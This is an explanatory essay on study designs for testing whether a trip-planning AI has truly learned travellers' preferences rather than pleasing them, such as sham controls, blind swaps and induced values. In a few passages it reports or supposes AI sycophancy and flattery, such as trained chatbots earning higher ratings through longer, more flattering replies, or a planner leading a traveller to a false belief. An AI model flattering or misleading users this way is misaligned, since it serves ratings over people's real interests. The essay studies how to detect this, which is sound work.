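To find out whether the planner has learned what the traveller wants or is just pleasant to use, researchers can vary what it has learned while keeping the interaction the same, or measure something that a pleasant interaction can't easily change.

### Crossing consultation with learning

Developers often compare a new planner, which asks questions and adapts to the answers, with an old one that does neither. If the new planner scores higher, they can't tell whether people liked the trips or liked being asked. A crossed design would vary the two separately. Only half the users would answer questions about their preferences before seeing any trips. Within each half, some users would get trips chosen to suit them, and the rest would get trips from a sham planner whose choices don't depend on the user. For users who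 answer no questions, the planner could learn from past bookings which trips would suit them.

Suppose the average scores, from 1 to 7, were:

| | Trips reflect the user | Trips ignore the user |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Not consulted | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The usual study would compare only 5.8 with 4.5 and find a gain of 1.3 points. With all four averages, the developers could divide up the gain:

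consultation: ((5.8 − 4.9) + (5.5 − 4.5)) / 2 = 0.95

learning: ((5.8 − 5.5) + (4.9 − 4.5)) / 2 = 0.35.

Nearly three quarters of the gain would come from consulting people.

The effect of learning is also much harder to detect. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group then needs about

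n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / difference²

people. That is about 14 for the difference of 1.3, but about 250 for the difference of 0.3 between real and sham trips among consulted users. A team with 14 people per group would detect the smaller difference only about one time in ten. The full crossed design is more economical, because all four groups help to estimate the effect of learning. About 93 people per group, or 370 in total, would be enough to detect the average effect of 0.35.

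The design resembles the *balanced placebo design* in medicine, which *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) describes. Researchers tell people they are getting either a drug or a placebo, and independently decide which one to give them. Comparing the four combinations shows how much of the effect comes from the drug and how much from expecting it. Researchers have used the design with healthy volunteers to study alcohol, caffeine and nicotine.

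The crossed design for the trip planner is a proposal, but researchers have already tested parts of it. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) compared real and sham output among users who had all been consulted. It evaluated MyPrivacy, an application that recommends privacy settings. Everyone saw the same interface, but one version ignored what people entered and always recommended the most popular settings. Users preferred the recommendations that took their answers into account.

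The most popular option is a hard sham to beat, because a planner has to learn something about individuals to do better. Random trips would be easier to beat, and users might notice that something was wrong. Researchers should also check whether the sham itself helps people, as Hsu and colleagues did when they tested whether people simply liked a shuffled feed.

### Keeping everything else the same

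A weakness of the crossed design is that the planner may learn more from answers than from past bookings, in which case the real trips for consulted users would also be better. One solution is to collect the same answers from everyone in advance but give a different reason for asking. Akbulut and colleagues had all participants fill in a survey about themselves, which took about 26 minutes and looked like an eligibility check. Only one group's chatbot then used the answers. That group found its chatbot much more personalized than the control group did, by about 0.8 standard deviations, but no more useful or competent.

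The same study shows how easily an unintended difference in manner can arise. Another group's chatbot was supposed to use summaries of earlier conversations. It had no summaries on the first day, but its instructions already told it to personalize its replies. That day, its users were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that the different instructions may explain this. A sham planner should therefore have the same instructions as the real one and differ only in the data it receives.

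Even if the two planners behave identically, the 0.95 points for consultation would combine several effects. Users may have enjoyed the attention, felt heard, felt that the result was partly theirs or expected more from a planner that had asked. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023) shows how to separate expectation from attention. In its main experiment, 85 people received painful heat on the arm while a sham machine supposedly reduced the pain. All of them first had sham genetic and skin tests. The researchers told one group that they would adjust the machine to the results, and told the other that the tests were for eligibility. Both groups heard explanations of similar length (280 and 298 words), and an assistant who did not know the group assignments collected the ratings.

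With the machine on, pain ratings fell by 5.8 points out of 100 in the "personalised" group and 1.4 in the other group. Both groups received about the same amount of attention, so attention can't explain the difference. A travel company could likewise ask users it hasn't consulted the same number of questions about something else, such as how they found the website.

Researchers can also vary only the description. In the trial behind *Optimizing Tailored Communications for Health Risk Assessment*, everyone received a tailored health report, but some people read beforehand that it was tailored and others that it was standard. If the trip planner's makers did the same and the scores differed, the difference would have to come from the description. Adding this test to the crossed design would increase the number of groups from four to eight, so a small team would probably have to choose between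 them.

### Deception and how to avoid it

Researchers who use sham systems usually have to deceive people. Miller and colleagues point out that this is worse than an ordinary drug trial, where participants know they may get a placebo. In the balanced placebo design, researchers lie to half the participants. The American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study is valuable enough and no honest method would work, and it forbids deception about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe distress. Researchers must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data.

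Miller and colleagues consider these rules insufficient, because people still can't decide whether they want to take part in a study that deceives them. They propose "authorized deception", in which the consent form says that the researchers "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and will explain later. This could make people suspicious. In one early experiment, students who had read that psychologists occasionally use deception reacted to the threat of a sham electric shock in the same way as students who had not, but that warning was much weaker than the one Miller and colleagues recommend.

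Participants can become suspicious even without a warning, and a study may lose data by excluding them. Sandra and colleagues recruited 106 people for their main experiment and excluded 12 because they mentioned or asked about the placebo effect. Six came from each group, so the exclusions probably did not favor either one. In a study of a trip planner, the exclusions might be uneven, because people who get sham trips have more reason to become suspicious. Excluding them would remove the least satisfied users of the sham.

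A trip planner's makers may be able to avoid lying altogether by letting everyone try two planners in random order and truthfully explaining that one uses each person's answers and the other does not, without saying which is which. This also takes fewer people, because each person gives both scores in the same mood and by the same private standard. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, about 100 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points, compared with 500 in two separate groups. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* cites the smaller sample as an ethical reason to use such designs when a study involves deception, since the researchers deceive fewer people.

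The honest version of the study has two disadvantages. People who know that a planner may be ignoring them will expect less from it than ordinary customers, so the study will not measure how much expectation adds to a normal score. Using the first planner may also change how people judge the second. For example, they may have discovered how much they dislike changing trains. Randomizing the order keeps this from favoring either planner on average, but the scores may still differ from those people would have given after using only one.

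*Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes a way to measure the effect of expecting a difference. Researchers tell all participants that they will get the drug once and the placebo once, but some get the drug twice and others get the placebo twice. If travellers in a similar study rated the same planner differently on the two occasions, the planner could not be the reason. However, this design requires deceiving participants, which the honest version avoids.

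### Using a stranger's planner

The fairest sham may be a real planner that has learned from someone else's answers. Psychologists use a *yoked control* for a similar purpose. They pair two participants, and the second receives whatever the first earns by responding, at the same moment and regardless of what the second does. In a yoked study of the trip planner, two travellers would answer the same questions, but both would see trips based on the first traveller's answers.

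If each person's answers are used to plan trips once for that person and once for a stranger, the two groups will see trips with the same average price, speed and polish. Everyone will also have had the same conversation. A difference in scores would therefore have to come from how well the trips match the person, not from warmth, expectation, a sense of ownership or the planner's general quality.

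Partners would need the same dates, destination and budget, or the stranger's trips would be obviously wrong. They would also need different tastes, because two people who both want the cheapest trip will be equally happy with each other's, even if the planner has learned perfectly. Researchers could also test whether larger differences in taste produce larger differences in satisfaction. If the planner has learned about individuals, the gap in satisfaction between people's own trips and the stranger's should be largest for the partners whose answers differ most.

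In a *blind swap*, each traveller tries two planners, one of which learned from her, and chooses between them without knowing which one it is. If the planners have learned nothing about individuals, people will choose their own about half the time. Choosing it 60 percent of the time would correspond to a utility difference of 0.4 under Bradley-Terry. With one choice per person, a study would need about 190 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference.

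Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. The researchers had trained one version of a small language model to adapt to each person's own ratings, and another on everyone's ratings together. Without knowing which was which, each person talked to both versions, the original model and a fourth version that had only a written description of that person. The table compares the other versions' ratings with the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

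| Version | Difference from the original model |
|---|---|
| Adapted to the person's own ratings | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 |
| Given a description of the person | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the 5.8-point gain came from learning what people in general liked, and the remaining 1.5 points or so came from adapting to the individual. Without the version trained on everyone's ratings, the researchers might have credited the whole gain to personalization.

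Part of the gain also came from length and sycophancy, which are unrelated to anyone's objective. Both trained versions wrote longer and more sycophantic replies than the original model, and people gave higher ratings to replies with either quality. The version adapted to individuals still beat the original after the researchers adjusted for length, but by less.

Kirk and colleagues also asked people which version's first reply seemed most personalized to them. In 79 percent of trials, people named the reply they liked best. Researchers who run a blind swap often ask participants to guess which planner is theirs, to check that they can't tell the difference. A correct guess may therefore only mean that participants liked their own planner more.

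*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) deals with ownership in another way. It compared two systems that learn which language model suits a user. Participants taught both at once by typing prompts and, for each system, choosing the better of two replies. Each system then selected a model, and participants compared the two models without knowing which system had selected which. Participants had put the same work into both systems, so pride in teaching could not favor either one. But the comparison shows only which system learned better, and one could have won even if both had learned little.

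A blind swap also can't rule out flattery. If a planner has learned which trip the traveller is already leaning towards, it will easily outscore a stranger's planner, even if it serves her less well.

### Choices the planner has not seen

A study could use the traveller's held-out choices instead of ratings. If she makes them on a plain page, the planner's manner should matter much less, since she is not judging the planner.

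*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) compared two ways of asking people which movements they preferred. Each participant answered 20 questions of each kind, and the researchers learned a separate reward function from each set of answers. They then showed the participant each function's best movement in 10 new environments and asked which one the participant preferred.

The two planners are easier to tell apart on cases where they disagree. Suppose the traveller picks the trip that is better by her real weights 80 percent of the time, and the researchers hold out 100 of her choices between two trips. If a planner that only minimizes changes agrees with the right planner on 90 of them, the right planner will predict 80 of her choices on average and the wrong one 74, a gap that is easy to overlook. If the researchers pick only cases on which the planners disagree, the right one will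 predict 80 percent of her choices on average and the wrong one 20 percent.

The cases should also involve large differences in value. In the earlier choice between a 5-hour direct trip and a 3.5-hour trip with one change, the faster trip was better for her by only 0.4 points. Under Bradley-Terry, she would choose it just 60 percent of the time, so her answer would say little about her weights. With a 6-hour direct trip and a 3-hour trip with one change, the difference is

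−2.3 − (−3.6) = 1.3,

and she would choose the faster trip 79 percent of the time. But researchers can't keep making the cases more extreme, since she may have no real opinion about journeys that she would never consider. They also have to think of the rival objectives first. A set of cases that separates time from changes may not reveal that the planner has misjudged how much she dislikes crowded platforms.

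People's mistakes limit what held-out choices can show. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 trials, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. This suggests that many of the choices were not very firm, though, as in the earlier experiments with photographs, it does not prove that they were arbitrary.

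Wu also trained reward models on data in which some of the choices were deliberately reversed. With 10 percent reversed, the models' accuracy in predicting choices fell by less than one percentage point. The gap between the scores for preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive, halving when about a sixth of the choices were reversed in a smaller model's data and about a third in a larger model's. Researchers should therefore look at how much probability the planner gave to each choice as well as how many choices it predicted correctly. Wilde and Alonso-Mora list both measures as suitable for studies with real users.

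It also helps to measure how consistent people are. In the PRISM-X study, participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, and their ratings and rankings gave the same favorite only 69 percent of the time. A system that predicted the favorite 69 percent of the time would have agreed with people about as often as they agreed with themselves. The trip planner's makers could repeat some questions and use how often people's answers agree as a realistic target.

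The planner may also predict the traveller's choices well because it has led her to believe something false, such as that connections always fail. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting the test choices before she uses the planner, though she may not have thought about her preferences by then.

### Paying people to pursue a known objective

Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties if they knew what each person wanted. Under the *induced value theory* that Smith (1976) set out in *Experimental economics*, an experimenter can give people a known objective by paying them according to a rule, provided they prefer more money to less.

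For example, a participant might receive €10 minus 60 cents for each hour of travel and 50 cents for each change. After talking with her, the planner would propose a trip. If it proposed the 5-hour direct train, she would earn €7.00, although the 3.5-hour trip with one change would have earned her €7.40. The difference, 40 cents, would be the planner's regret. Participants should have different rules, so that the planner can't succeed by guessing what most people want.

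Studies of preference learning have often assigned objectives through instructions. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), participants played mushroom foragers. They learned to calculate a mushroom's tastiness from a formula, then compared mushrooms according to six different formulas. In *CRED* (2026), participants compared a robot's movements, using instructions that defined which movements were better. The researchers could then calculate the correlation between the learned reward function and the true one. Participants also rated how easy the comparisons were, so the study measured the experience of answering separately from what the system learned. Paying participants according to the formula would give them another reason to follow it.

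The trip planner's makers could also use induced values to test how well their satisfaction scores indicate that the planner has the right weights. They could give some participants a planner with the right weights and others an equally friendly planner with wrong ones, then compare how often each gets a 6 or 7. This would measure the two percentages that were assumed in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

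Inducing values with a payment rule removes nearly all the rival explanations, because researchers judge the planner by that rule and not by anyone's opinion. Flattery does not affect the result unless it leads people to give worse answers. The method is fairly cheap, since it requires no real journeys and no deception.

Its main weakness is that participants are given an objective instead of using their own. A planner may be good at recovering three weights that someone has just read on a card, but bad at helping people who have never thought about how much they dislike changing trains. Small payments may also fail to override people's real tastes, so someone who hates night trains might avoid them even when the rule pays more for taking them. Participants with a formula can also check a trip's value more easily than real travellers can, so their satisfaction scores are probably more accurate.

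### Later ratings and independent judges

When people have their own objectives, researchers can ask for another rating after the trip. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a second rating revealed which shopping assistant was worse, but shoppers who had bought nothing gave it without any new information, so they didn't know whether they had missed a good product. The traveller likewise doesn't know about a direct train that the planner never showed her. Researchers should show her the best alternatives before asking whether she would choose the same trip again.

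Luck can also distort later ratings. If travellers miss a connection half the time but one traveller makes it, she may praise a planner that took a bad risk on her behalf. Telling her how often people miss the connection would help. Some people will also defend a choice because they made it, and delaying the rating does not remove that bias.

Waiting also means losing some participants. About 10 percent of the people who began Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study did not finish it. If dissatisfied travellers are less likely to answer a message two weeks later, the average score will rise without any improvement in the planner.

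Judges who took no part in the conversation can compare replies without being influenced by the pleasure of being consulted. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers saw a user's stated preference, a request and replies from two systems in random order, without knowing which system had written which. They chose the reply that fitted the preference better while also dealing with the request. In 96 comparisons, the paper's own method won 43, lost 31 and tied 22. In another 100, taken from tutoring conversations, it won 47, lost 35 and tied 18. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance, so a study with outside judges still needs a large sample.

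Judges know only what someone has written down about the user. If the traveller says that price matters most but would gladly pay €40 for comfort, judges will reward a planner that puts price first. Like users, they may also be impressed by length or polish.

Replacing human judges with a language model would be cheaper. In the test with three volunteers, a model agreed with the majority on 76 percent of the single replies and 73 percent of the tutoring conversations. Kirk and colleagues tried a harder task and had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four versions almost as the real people did. But when they read a participant's actual conversations, they picked that person's favorite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Simulated users may therefore help show which method is better on average, but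 they are poor evidence of what one traveller wants.

### Which design rules out which explanation

The table shows which explanations for a good result each design can rule out. It leaves out training on the score, because any of these measures can guard against that as long as the developers never train on the measure.

| Design | Expectation and politeness | Feeling consulted or proud of the result | Flattery | Good guesses about people in general | A rival objective that usually behaves the same |
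|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and sham trips, all users consulted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the sham offers popular trips | No |
| Yoked control or blind swap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Held-out choices | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes, if compared with the popular choice | Yes, for the rivals it was designed to separate |
| Induced values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the payment rules vary | Yes, if the trips vary enough |
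| Ratings after the outcome | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Independent judges | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, if compared with the popular choice | No |

Induced values do best in the table, but they are the only method here that does not test what people themselves want, so they are most useful alongside a blind swap or held-out choices.

### A minimum protocol for a small team

A small team could combine the most useful parts with about 100 participants and no deception:

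1. Before collecting data, write down two or three wrong objectives that could have earned the planner its current scores. Find ten pairs of realistic trips on which these objectives disagree.
2. Recruit people with varied tastes who have no connection to the team. Before they use the planner, ask them to choose from each of the ten pairs on a plain page. Never give these choices to the planner.
3. Have the planner ask everyone the same questions. Match each person with a stranger who has the same route, dates and budget.
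4. Show each person one proposal based on their own answers and one based on the stranger's, in random order and the same format. Explain that one of them comes from another person's answers. Ask for a rating of each and a choice between them.
5. Repeat three of the ten pairs at the end, with the options in reverse order, to measure how consistent people are.
6. Contact everyone who travelled, including those who gave low ratings. Ask what happened, show them the best alternative they had not seen and ask whether they would still take the same trip.
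7. Report every result, along with the number of people who dropped out.

If the planner has learned about individuals, people should tend to prefer the proposals based on their own answers, and the planner should predict the ten choices better than a program that always picks the most popular option. If people prefer those proposals but the planner fails to predict their choices, it may have learned only something superficial, such as which words each person likes to read. If it passes both tests but many people would switch trips afterwards, it may have learned what they were inclined to choose at the time rather than what they would want with more information.

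With 100 people, the team could miss a difference in ratings much smaller than 0.3 points. It should report the range of differences that fit the data, and not treat an unclear result as proof that the planner has learned nothing. A team that can't wait for people to travel could replace the sixth step with an induced-value test, which takes an afternoon but gives less evidence about real preferences.

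A team that has only ratings can still publish them if it describes what it measured. For the trip planner, a fair statement would be: "On the evening they booked, users rated the planner 5.8 out of 7 on average. We did not test whether it had learned their preferences, or whether they were still satisfied after travelling." The team should not write that the planner "understands its users" or "is aligned with their preferences". If most users agreed with the item "it understood me", the team can report that most users felt understood.

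If a team randomly assigned people to two versions that differed only in how they turned answers into weights, it can make the stronger claim that users preferred the trips proposed with the new weights. It should add that the new weights might only be a better guess about travellers in general, or a better match for what people were already leaning towards.
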